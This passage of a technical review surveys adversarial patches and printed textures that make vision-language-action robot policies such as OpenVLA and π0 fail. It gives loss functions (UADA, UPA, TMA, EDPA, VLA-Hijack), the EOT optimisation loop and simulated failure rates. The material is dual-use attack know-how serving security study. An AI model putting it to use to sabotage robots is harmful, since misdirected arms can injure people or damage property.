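# Adversarial patches and printed textures that change what robots do

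## What is a robot policy, and how can a printed pattern attack it?

A robot policy is a program that turns what a robot senses, and what its user tells it to do, into movements. For the systems discussed here, developers record people steering robots through tasks many thousands of times, then train a neural network to reproduce what the people did. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers make a VLA by taking a model trained on images and text from the web and training it further on robot demonstrations. The VLA then takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and outputs actions.

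Anything the camera sees is therefore an input to the controller. An adversarial patch is a flat printed pattern optimised to make a model err when the pattern appears in the image. An adversarial texture is a similarly optimised pattern that covers the surface of a three-dimensional object. A patch lying near a robot arm, or a texture on the bowl it should pick up, can send the arm off course even though the user's instruction has not changed.

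### One control step

OpenVLA makes a convenient example, because its developers published its parameters and attack researchers have used it heavily. At each step, as *OpenVLA* (2024) describes, the model receives one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and the instruction. Two vision encoders (networks that turn an image into lists of numbers) process the image square by square. A small projector network then converts the result into the format in which the language model represents words, so that image and instruction form a single sequence. The language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, continues that sequence with seven tokens, one for each number in the action. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, an early attack study, treat the action as a list of seven numbers:

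$$a = (p_1, p_2, p_3, r_1, r_2, r_3, g)$$

The three $p$ terms shift the gripper along three axes, the three $r$ terms rotate it, and $g$ opens or closes it. The first six are changes from the gripper's current position and orientation.

A language model can only pick from a fixed list of tokens, so OpenVLA's developers had to convert each continuous number into a discrete step. For each dimension, they divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. With the full range, a few outlying movements would have made the bins coarser. They then replaced the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary with these bins. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the earlier models RT-1 and RT-2 also used 256 bins. Neighbouring bins are only about 0.007 apart in the set-up that Wang and colleagues attacked, so a mistake of one bin has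 almost no effect on the arm.

The arm carries out its small movement, the scene changes, the camera takes another picture, and the same instruction goes in again. This cycle is the closed loop. OpenVLA completes about six rounds a second on a consumer graphics card, and Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tex3D*, a study of adversarial textures, that even simple tasks take hundreds of steps. Because the instruction never changes and OpenVLA gets no separate reading of the robot's joints, the image is its only evidence of where the gripper and the bowl are and how far the task has progressed.

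A closed loop can correct errors, because a gripper that strays to the left also appears further left in the next picture. It can also compound them if training did not prepare the model for the stray position. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) note in *π0* that high-quality demonstrations contain few mistakes and so teach a model little about recovering from them. Partly for this reason, they train their model first on a large, varied collection and only then on curated examples.

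### Movements in chunks

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, does without action tokens. It predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements, as continuous numbers, with fifty movements to a chunk. Its inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles.

The chunk comes out of a procedure called flow matching. During training, the developers take a demonstrated chunk $A$ and a chunk of pure random noise $\epsilon$, and blend them in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

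$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

The network learns to predict the direction $A - \epsilon$, which leads from the noise to the demonstration, given the images, the instruction and the joint angles. At run time there is no demonstration. The model starts from fresh noise and follows its own predicted direction $v$ in ten small steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v(A^{\tau}, o)$$

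where $o$ stands for everything the robot has observed. The costly part of the computation, which processes the images and the instruction, runs once per chunk, and all ten steps reuse its results. A pattern that distorts those results therefore bears on every step from noise to movement. On the other hand, the noise differs each time, so the pattern has to work from many starting points.

π0 does not check the camera after each movement. Black and colleagues run 16 actions before the next look on robots that move at 20 commands a second, and 25 on those that move at 50, which leaves the robot without new visual information for 0.8 or 0.5 seconds. One misleading picture thus commits the arm to half a second of motion or more.

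Both formats remain in use. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review, calls binning the most common approach, but several recent large models use flow matching. *ScaleVLA* (2026), with 552 billion parameters, needs four steps to produce a chunk, and *CogACT2* (2026) produces 30 actions at a time and predicts the clean chunk directly instead of a direction. Not every VLA outputs seven numbers. The model behind *π\*0.6* (2025) issues joint angles and gripper commands 50 times a second. The attack surface is the same in all of them because the camera image still shapes the movement.

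### What the attacker may change

The studies share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. The attacker changes only how something in the scene looks, not the model's parameters, the robot's state or the instruction. This sets the subject apart from attacks that reword the command, place readable text in view or tamper with the training data. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) deliberately excludes instruction attacks, on the grounds that a robot at work faces a fairly constant scene but varying commands, so an attack on the scene has a more lasting effect.

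For a patch, the change to the image is easy to write down. With $x$ as the clean image, $\delta$ now as the patch, and $m$ as a mask that is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, the model receives

$$x' = x \odot (1-m) + \delta \odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Many experiments do exactly this in software and paste the patch into the picture, which spares the attacker the printer, the lighting and the angle of the table. For a texture, Chen and colleagues describe an object by its corner points, its faces and a map of surface colours, and they alter only the colours. The bowl keeps its shape and is as easy to grasp as before, so any new failure comes from how it looks.

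Four more terms recur.

- A white-box attacker can read the model's structure and parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which indicate how each pixel of the pattern should change to push the output in a given direction. Reading is all the term implies; the attacker still cannot alter the model.
- A black-box attacker knows no more than an ordinary user, and at most can query the model. One way round this is to optimise the pattern on a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, and rely on the effect carrying over. Cheng and colleagues point out that open VLAs descend from vision-language models that anyone can download.
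- An untargeted attack only has to make the robot fail. A targeted attack aims at a behaviour the attacker chose.
- A universal pattern is one meant to work across many scenes, tasks or instructions, so that the attacker need not make a new one for each.

### From image labels to steering wheels

The technique is older than VLAs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that would make a classifier $f$ return a chosen wrong label $l$:

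$$\min \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

They found changes that people could hardly see, and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". In their experiment with handwritten digits, the network misread every digit carrying a small, optimised change, but still correctly labelled about half the digits under much larger random noise that made them barely readable to people. The size of a change therefore did not determine whether it fooled the network. Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data, which is the effect surrogate attacks exploit.

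Such changes tended to stop working once the image was printed and photographed from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average result over random viewpoints, distances, lighting and camera noise rather than the result for one picture. They applied it to the surface colours of a 3D-printed turtle, and a standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled as one in 59 of 100.

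Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on hiding the change at all. They filled one region of the image with an arbitrary pattern $p$ and maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,k}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,k,t))\right]$$

Here $A$ is the operation that inserts the patch into image $x$ at location $k$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the attacker's target label. Averaging over many images makes the patch universal. On a photograph of a table with a banana, the classifier went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% in "toaster" when the printed patch was placed beside the banana.

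Attacks on road signs made adversarial patterns a safety concern. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign, and a classifier labeled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The paper assumes an attacker who cannot control the vehicle's systems but can modify objects the vehicle depends on, which is much the same threat model that robot researchers use now.

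Those figures describe classifiers that the researchers had built themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This is probably in part because these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. However, the other two combinations worked every time, so the result does not show that commercial systems are safe from these attacks.

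### When the output is a movement

Driving research also moved from attacking a model's labels to attacking its movements before VLAs existed. *DeepBillboard* (2018) optimised a roadside billboard to shift a driving model's steering angle over a sequence of frames as the car approached, and observed that a pattern tuned for one frame could do worse overall. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) painted patterns on a simulated road and scored them by the driving infractions that followed.

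*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest account of the difficulty. It describes an attack on a lane-centring system using a printed sheet that resembles a dirty road repair. The car limited how fast its steering could turn, so even a wildly wrong output in one frame could shift it sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph. Leaving a motorway lane took 0.735 metres, so the patch had to work in frame after frame. Each success also moved the car and changed what the camera captured next, so a pattern optimised on recordings of normal driving would not have fitted the new views. Sato and colleagues therefore used a model of the car's motion to generate those views during optimisation. The resulting patch succeeded in over 97.5% of cases, in less than a second on average.

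A robot arm poses the same problem. Unlike a wrong label, a wrong movement can be off by a little or a lot, and most errors are harmless. Nobody would notice if OpenVLA chose the action bin next to the correct one. An effective pattern has to cause errors that are large enough, or that persist in the same direction for long enough, to exceed the control loop's corrections. It must also keep working as those errors change the camera's view. One obstacle from the road-sign tests is absent, however, because OpenVLA uses only the current image. It doesn't remember where it located the bowl a second ago, so a correct reading in one frame gives no protection in the next.

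A patch that changes a model's raw output can also have a more limited effect on the moving system. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patches on current driving planners using recorded drives. The patches lowered one planner's performance by at most 3.3%, although digital changes to the image degraded it substantially. In one representative drive, the patches caused frontal collisions but never made the car leave the road or drive against the lane direction.

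### LIBERO and the failure rate

A robot can take a wrong action and still complete its task, so researchers who attack VLAs mostly measure the failure rate, the share of attempts in which the robot does not complete what its user asked. They usually measure it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built the benchmark to study how a robot can keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Attack studies use four of its suites, with ten tasks each.

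In Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart. In Object, the robot picks and places a different item in each task. In Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same, and only what the robot should do with them changes. The tasks in Long are longer sequences of activities. The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether object A is on object B, and ends the attempt as a success when all of them hold. Wang, Han and colleagues ran each task 50 times, or 500 attempts per suite, and counted an attempt as failed when it ran past a step limit.

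Policies also fail with no attacker about. Chen and colleagues measured these failure rates, in per cent, on unaltered scenes:

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 15.6 | 11.8 | 23.6 | 45.4 | 24.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| π0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, and π0.5 is the successor of π0. The gap between the rows matters when interpreting attack results, because a 50% failure rate on Long would be far above normal for π0.5 but close to normal for OpenVLA. The measure also doesn't show how serious a failure is, since an arm that hovers until time runs out and one that sweeps a glass off the table each count as one failure.

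Clutter alone also has some effect. When Wang, Han and colleagues put a patch of random noise into the scene, OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 15.3% to 28.8% on Spatial but barely changed on Object and Goal. Optimisation can be credited only if an optimised pattern causes more failures than the noise patch, not just more than a scene with no patch.

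## How is a pattern that disrupts a robot found?

An attacker can find such a pattern with the same method that developers use to train the policy. In training, a program compares the network's outputs with demonstrated actions and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the pattern's pixels until the outputs are wrong. This requires gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access to either the policy or a surrogate.

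### The optimisation loop

Wang and colleagues start from a patch of random pixels and then repeat the same few steps against OpenVLA:

1. Take a small batch of recorded camera frames, each with its instruction and the action that the demonstrator took.
2. Draw a random transformation, such as a rotation, apply it, and paste the patch into the frames.
3. Run the frozen policy on the altered frames with the original instruction, and read off the probability of every action bin.
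4. Compute a loss, a single number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants.
5. Trace the loss back through the language model, the projector and the vision encoders to the patch. The result is a gradient for each pixel.
6. Move every pixel of the patch a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, keep it within the range of valid colours, and go back to the start.

In general form, the attacker looks for

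$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\ell,y)\sim D,\; t\sim T}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x \oplus t(\delta),\, \ell),\; y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of permitted patches, which fixes their size and range of colours. Each draw from the collection of recordings $D$ gives a frame $x$, an instruction $\ell$ and a demonstrated action $y$. The transformation $t$ comes from the range $T$, and $x \oplus t(\delta)$ is the frame with the transformed patch pasted in. The frozen policy is $f$, the attacker's loss is $\mathcal{L}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the draws. Averaging over $D$ tends to make the patch universal, and averaging over $T$ is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

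Wang and colleagues made 100,000 small changes to the patch, in 2,000 rounds of 50 updates each, with batches of six frames. They needed only one data-centre graphics card with 40 GB of memory. More updates per round made the action errors larger, but beyond a certain point the errors grew more slowly while the running time kept increasing.

Nobody can compute an average over every possible viewpoint, so EOT estimates it. Athalye and colleagues draw new transformations at each gradient step, so over thousands of steps they test the pattern across the whole range. The gradient has to pass back through each transformation to reach the pattern. This is easy for rotating, shifting or brightening a picture, which only require simple arithmetic on pixels. Three-dimensional objects take more computation because a program must render each new pose, so they average over 40 poses at a time and reuse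 up to 80% of them in the next step.

The attacker generally has to change an image more to make it work across a wider range of transformations. In simulated tests, flat pictures produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of random views on average, and textured objects did so in 83.4%.

The pattern is also prepared only for what the attacker put into $T$. For their printed turtle, Athalye and colleagues even included the printer's colour errors. Wang and colleagues used a much narrower range, a random rotation $\theta$ of up to 30 degrees combined with a slant of up to 0.2 in each direction:

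$$t = \begin{pmatrix}1 & s_y\\ s_x & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta & -\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

This roughly imitates a change of camera angle, but not a lamp or a printer.

### Why one bin is not enough

The attacker must also choose a loss. For an image classifier this is simple, because an attack succeeds once the correct label is no longer the most probable one, so the attacker can just lower that label's probability. Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to OpenVLA as a baseline. They optimize the patch to maximize cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct bin.

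Neighbouring bins, however, are only about 0.007 apart and stand for almost the same movement. *FreeSpeed* (2026), a study of how to make robot policies run faster or slower, reports that LIBERO's controller limits each action value to between −1 and 1 and translates a value of 1 into a shift of 5 centimetres or a rotation of 0.5 radians. An error of one bin therefore moves the gripper about 0.35 millimetres too far or turns it about 0.2 degrees too much.

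The same one-bin error repeated over two hundred steps would put the gripper 7 centimetres off, enough to miss a bowl, but closed-loop control can correct such a slow drift. An error from the middle of the range to its end moves the gripper the same distance in two steps, leaving far less time for correction.

### Pushing an action to its limit: UADA

The Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) takes the size of the error into account. For each attacked dimension $i$ of the action, Wang and colleagues first pick whichever end of the range is further from the demonstrated value $y_i$:

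$$e_i = \begin{cases} y_i^{\max} & \text{if } |y_i^{\max}-y_i| \ge |y_i^{\min}-y_i| \\ y_i^{\min} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They can't simply measure the distance from the executed action to $e_i$. The robot executes the most probable bin, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the same bin on top, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere. They use a "soft action" instead, the average of all bin values $v_b$ weighted by their probabilities $P_{i,b}$, and minimise its squared distance from the far end:

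$$s_i = \sum_b P_{i,b}\, v_b, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{UADA}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{i}(s_i - e_i)^2$$

A small example with five bins makes this concrete. The bin values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and the correct bin is 0.4. The top of the range is 0.6 away and the bottom only 0.2, so $e = 1.0$. Without a patch, the policy gives the bins probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0 and 0. The soft action is

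$$0.1\times0.2 + 0.8\times0.4 + 0.1\times0.6 = 0.40$$

and the loss is $(0.40-1.0)^2 = 0.36$. Now suppose a patch changes the probabilities to 0.05, 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The soft action rises to 0.77 and the loss drops to about 0.053. The most probable bin is now 1.0, so the arm makes the largest movement available. The table adds two other outcomes that a patch might produce.

| Outcome | Bin probabilities | Soft action | UADA loss | Probability of correct bin | Executed value |
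|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| Shift to the far end | 0.05, 0.15, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.053 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Shift to the next bin | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| Split | 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

The shift to the next bin is the better attack by cross-entropy, because it leaves the correct bin with a probability of only 0.10, but with 256 bins it would hardly move the arm. The split outcome is the better attack by UADA's measure, but it also shows a weakness of the soft action. The average has moved a long way and the loss has fallen by more than two thirds, yet the correct bin is still the most probable, so the robot does exactly what it should. A falling loss therefore does not guarantee that the movement changes, and the only way to find out is to run the robot.

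### Turning the movement, or fixing it: UPA and TMA

The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) uses only the three numbers that shift the gripper through space and treats them as an arrow. With $p$ as the correct arrow and $\hat{p}$ as the one that the policy produces when the patch is in view, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UPA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat{p}\cdot p}{\|\hat{p}\|\,\|p\|} + \beta\,\frac{1}{\|\hat{p}-p\|_2}\right]$$

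The fraction after $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The fraction after $\beta$ shrinks as the tips of the arrows move apart, and becomes very large when the patch has almost no effect.

If the correct movement is (0.4, 0, 0), with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a slight deviation to (0.4, 0.1, 0) gives a loss of 2.78, a sideways movement of (0, 0.3, 0) gives 0.40, and a full reversal to (−0.4, 0, 0) gives −0.55. Wang and colleagues tried four combinations of weights, and this one caused the most failures, with an average failure rate of 93.4% against 86.5% to 90.5% for the others. Weighting direction more heavily than distance therefore seems to work better, although the differences are small.

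In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker picks a value $y_T$ for one or more dimensions and trains the patch to make the policy output it, whatever the scene:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TMA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}\big(f(x \oplus t(\delta),\ell),\, y_T\big)\right]$$

CE is again cross-entropy, but the attacker now minimises it, measuring it against the chosen bin instead of the correct one. In the main experiments the chosen value is 0, which for a position dimension means the arm should stop moving along that axis.

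### Results in simulation

For the simulated tests, Wang and colleagues optimised their patches on recordings from LIBERO's Long suite, against the version of OpenVLA trained for that suite. They then tested the patches on all four suites, each with its own version of OpenVLA, so three of the four models had played no part in the optimisation. Each patch covered 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels. For each suite, they placed the patch upright at a fixed spot where it did not hide the objects the robot needed. This placement rules out simple obstruction as an explanation for the patches' effect, but because it was fixed, the tests do not measure whether EOT made the patches robust to a changed viewpoint.

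Two other groups have repeated the experiments on OpenVLA. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) averages results over three series of 500 attempts per suite and includes a patch of random noise for comparison. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares a wide range of attacks under one protocol. The table gives failure rates in per cent; those of Wang and colleagues come from a preprint of their paper.

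| Study | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | none | 15.3 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 46.3 |
| | UADA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | UPA | 100 | 83.4 | 93.4 | 96.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | none | 14.1 | 12.0 | 26.9 | 48.1 |
| | random noise | 34.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 | 74.9 |
| | UADA | 98.9 | 92.5 | 98.6 | 99.6 |
| | UPA | 99.1 | 92.1 | 98.9 | 99.6 |
| Li and colleagues | UADA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
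| | UPA | 96.0 | 98.6 | 85.6 | 96.4 |
| | TMA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

It is therefore well established, at least in simulation, that OpenVLA fails almost completely under an optimised patch. The share of the failure due to optimisation varies by suite. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, UADA raised the failure rate 53 to 64 percentage points above that of plain noise on Spatial, Object and Goal, but only 25 on Long, where the failure rate with noise alone was already 75%. Noise also did more damage in these runs than in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who saw almost no effect on Object and Goal. Patch placement may be one reason, since any patch that covers the bowl gets in the way.

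The specialised losses look less necessary than the argument about neighbouring bins would suggest. The plain cross-entropy baseline also reached 100% on all four suites. UADA's advantage appears only in a finer measure that Wang and colleagues call normalised action discrepancy (NAD), which divides the error in each attacked dimension by the largest error possible there and averages over the $n$ dimensions:

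$$\text{NAD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|\hat{a}_i - a_i|}{d_i^{\max}}$$

When the patch attacked only the first position dimension, the error averaged 18.1% of the largest possible error with UADA and 14.1% with the baseline. The largest possible error is always at least half the range, so the baseline's average error was at least 18 bins, which means it did not get stuck at the neighbouring bin. UADA's larger errors matter for the risk of a collision, but the failure rate was already at its maximum, so UADA could not raise it.

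TMA was effective against nearly every dimension, with predicted values coming within about three to seven bins of the target on average. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA failed in 23.5% of attempts without a patch. Patches meant to hold one position dimension at 0 raised this to between 96.8% and 97.8%, and a patch aimed at the gripper raised it to 84.1%. The smallest increase, to 73.4%, was for rotation around the x-axis. In one case that Wang and colleagues examined, the robot still picked up the bowl because the task did not require that rotation.

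Larger movements were harder to induce accurately. For a full-size movement along the first axis, the average error grew to between 0.107 and 0.132, or 15 to 19 bins, and the failure rates were 74.2% and 78.4%. Keeping the arm still along that axis was easier and more disruptive than forcing a full-size movement.

Wang and colleagues tested TMA patches covering 3%, 5%, 7% and 10% of the image. Larger patches brought the predicted action closer to the target and markedly raised the failure rate, because the attacker could alter more pixels. The researchers chose 5% as a compromise between the strength of the attack and how noticeable the patch was.

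### Patches made from real recordings

The paper's tables labelled "physical" report tests in simulation. Wang and colleagues optimised the patch against the original OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 recordings of real robots, then pasted it into simulated LIBERO scenes without printing it. The tables measure how well the patch still works when both the scenery and the model version change. The trials on a real arm are a separate experiment. Failure rates and NAD are again in per cent.

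| Loss | Attacked dimensions | NAD | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy baseline | first position | 26.7 | 85.4 | 56.4 | 77.3 | 65.8 |
| Cross-entropy baseline | all positions | 23.8 | 78.1 | 46.7 | 52.4 | 56.7 |
| UADA | first position | 31.9 | 73.4 | 33.5 | 41.7 | 62.3 |
| UADA | all positions | 26.4 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 32.1 | 60.5 |
| UPA | all positions | 26.9 | 86.4 | 42.7 | 53.3 | 61.2 |

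The patches still do harm, but far less than before. On Long, the most effective patch adds about 20 percentage points to the normal failure rate of 46.3%. The simple baseline also causes more failures than UADA and UPA on Object, Goal and Long, even though UADA has the highest NAD. Larger errors in single actions evidently do not necessarily lead to more failed tasks. TMA remained most effective when it attacked the first position dimension, with an average failure rate of 89.1%. The rate fell to 46.2% when it attacked one of the rotation dimensions.

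### What the recorded frames leave out

All these losses are computed on single frames from recordings of the robot doing its job properly, so they don't account for what the camera sees after a patch has pushed the arm off course. Unlike Sato and colleagues with their road patch, Wang and colleagues simulate no motion during optimisation, so their procedure doesn't ensure that the patch keeps working after the robot's first mistake. In simulated tests it usually did keep working, which suggests that its effect does not depend much on the arm's position.

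The choice of frames still matters. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team despite the names, argue in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* that a real attacker would see at most the beginning of a task. They optimised patches on the first 10 to 40 frames of runs that can last from 220 to 520 steps. With 10 frames, the success rates of UADA, UPA and TMA on OpenVLA were between 12.0% and 37.3%. With 30 frames, they rose in every suite, to between 44.4% and 63.8%. Using 40 frames brought no consistent further gain.

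These numbers are not comparable with the near-total failures above. The 2026 team gave every attack just 50 iterations, and the lowest figure, 12.0% on Long, is well below the rate at which OpenVLA fails there with no patch, so the two scales almost certainly differ. Comparisons within the study are safer, and there the team's own attack reached 71.7% to 89.7% with 40 frames, against 46.1% to 61.9% for the three older ones. Part of its loss resembles UPA, but it favours whichever of 100 sampled directions would put the sharpest bend in the path so far, rather than turning the arm away from its correct direction. The other part shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction.

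The losses also depend on how a policy expresses its actions. UADA's soft action requires bins with an order and a value, and Li and colleagues could run UADA and UPA only on models that use bins. One of these, SpatialVLA, whose bins form a grid adapted to the data, failed in 39% of attempts under UADA, 44% under UPA and 55% under TMA. Li and colleagues could run only TMA on a version of π0 that encodes movements as tokens in another format, and the robot failed in 25% of attempts. They caution that these rates include failures that would have happened anyway. A flow-matching policy has no bin probabilities. Xu and colleagues avoid tying an attack to one output format by leaving the action out of the loss and targeting the vision encoder's output, the policy's internal representation of the scene.

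## What does the pattern change inside the policy?

A patch may cover only 5% of the camera image, so most of the scene reaches the policy intact. To ruin a movement, the patch has to disturb the vision encoder's description of the image, the attention layers that combine this description with the instruction, or the part that produces the action. Researchers have built attacks on all three.

A feature plot or an attention map shows that the network's internal values differ when a patch is in view, but the difference could be a side effect rather than the cause of the robot's failure. An intervention gives stronger evidence because the researcher changes one thing, such as the attacker's loss or the parts of the image that the network can use, and checks whether the robot's success changes too.

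### Image features

Xu and colleagues attack the vectors that the vision encoder produces, one for each small square of the image. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) needs the parameters of the encoders but not those of the language model. Let $p_i$ be the vector for square $i$ of the clean image, $p'_i$ the vector for the same square with the patch in the picture, and $w_j$ the vector for word $j$ of the instruction. One loss measures how much the patch changes the match between image and text:

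$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\right|$$

There are $N$ squares and $M$ words. If a square showing the bowl has a similarity of 0.3 to the word "bowl", a fall to 0.1 counts as much as a rise to 0.5.

The other loss measures how far the patched vectors have moved from the clean ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)}$$

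It is low when each clean vector resembles its own patched version far more than the patched versions of other squares. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates good matches from poor ones. With 256 squares and no square matching itself better than any other, the loss is $\ln 256$, or about 5.5. (The preprint prints the two formulas under each other's headings.)

EDPA brings its two losses to a similar scale, then optimizes the patch to maximize $0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$. Most squares lie outside the patch, so the attack can raise these averages substantially only by changing how the encoder represents the rest of the scene. This is possible because the encoder's layers pass information between squares.

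OpenVLA failed in every attempt on all four suites. The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, of two models that also have a wrist camera. For these two models, Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera view.

| Model | Patch | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | none | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| | random noise | 8.1 | 15.9 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
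| | EDPA | 39.7 | 52.3 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| π0 | none | 3.5 | 2.3 | 12.0 | 40.8 |
| | random noise | 4.0 | 4.3 | 17.5 | 51.9 |
| | EDPA | 29.8 | 39.5 | 44.3 | 70.7 |

On average, EDPA raised the failure rate by about 50 percentage points more than noise did on OpenVLA-OFT, and by about 26 more on π0. The π0 figures for Long are harder to interpret because this version of the model failed there in 40.8% of attempts without a patch, compared with 7.2% for the version Chen and colleagues tested.

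Neither loss contains an action, so these runs show that changing the features is enough to make a robot fail. Breaking the match with the instruction does not seem necessary. When Xu and colleagues varied the weights on the two losses, OpenVLA failed under every mixture, including either loss alone, and π0 failed more often the more weight they gave to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$. But the experiments don't identify which features matter.

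### How the policy locates its own arm

Xu and colleagues noticed that EDPA, UADA and UPA patches all developed structures resembling a robot arm, although none of the losses was designed to produce one. They suggest that the vision encoder has overfitted to robot arms, which appear in every third-person training image and fill much of it.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude more specifically in *VLA-Hijack* that a policy has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. OpenVLA is especially vulnerable because it can locate the gripper only in the image. Suppose the gripper is 30 cm from the left edge of the table and the bowl is 50 cm from that edge. The correct movement is 20 cm to the right, but if the policy mistakes a patch at 70 cm for the gripper, it will move 20 cm to the left. A neural network need not subtract the two positions explicitly, but its output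 has to depend on the difference between them. The closed loop may not correct the error, because the patch stays put while the arm moves, so the apparent distance to the bowl never shrinks.

Policies rely on the robot's appearance even without an attacker. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) erased parts of the robot from one simulated camera view while leaving the physics unchanged. Without joint readings, π0.5 normally completed about 95% of its tasks. Erasing the gripper's fingers from the wrist view cut this to 25.3%. In the scene view, the gripper's palm mattered more, and π0.5 still succeeded in 75.3% of attempts when the palm was the only visible part of the robot. Joint readings partly made up for the erased parts, but the released version of π0.5 for LIBERO doesn't use them. Erasing the objects from the scene view also reduced success, to between 36.0% and 57.3%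 across the two models tested.

LIBERO may also encourage reliance on the image. According to *Let It Be Simple* (2026), LIBERO's fixed scenes let a policy estimate most of the arm's state from vision. A policy without joint readings reproduced recorded movements about as accurately as one with them, although it failed when run in closed loop.

VLA-Hijack disrupts the features of the real arm and supplies a false one. Its suppression loss is a weighted average of the similarity between clean and patched vectors:

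$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i \cos(p'_i,p_i)}{\sum_i W_i}, \qquad W_i = 1 + 2s_i$$

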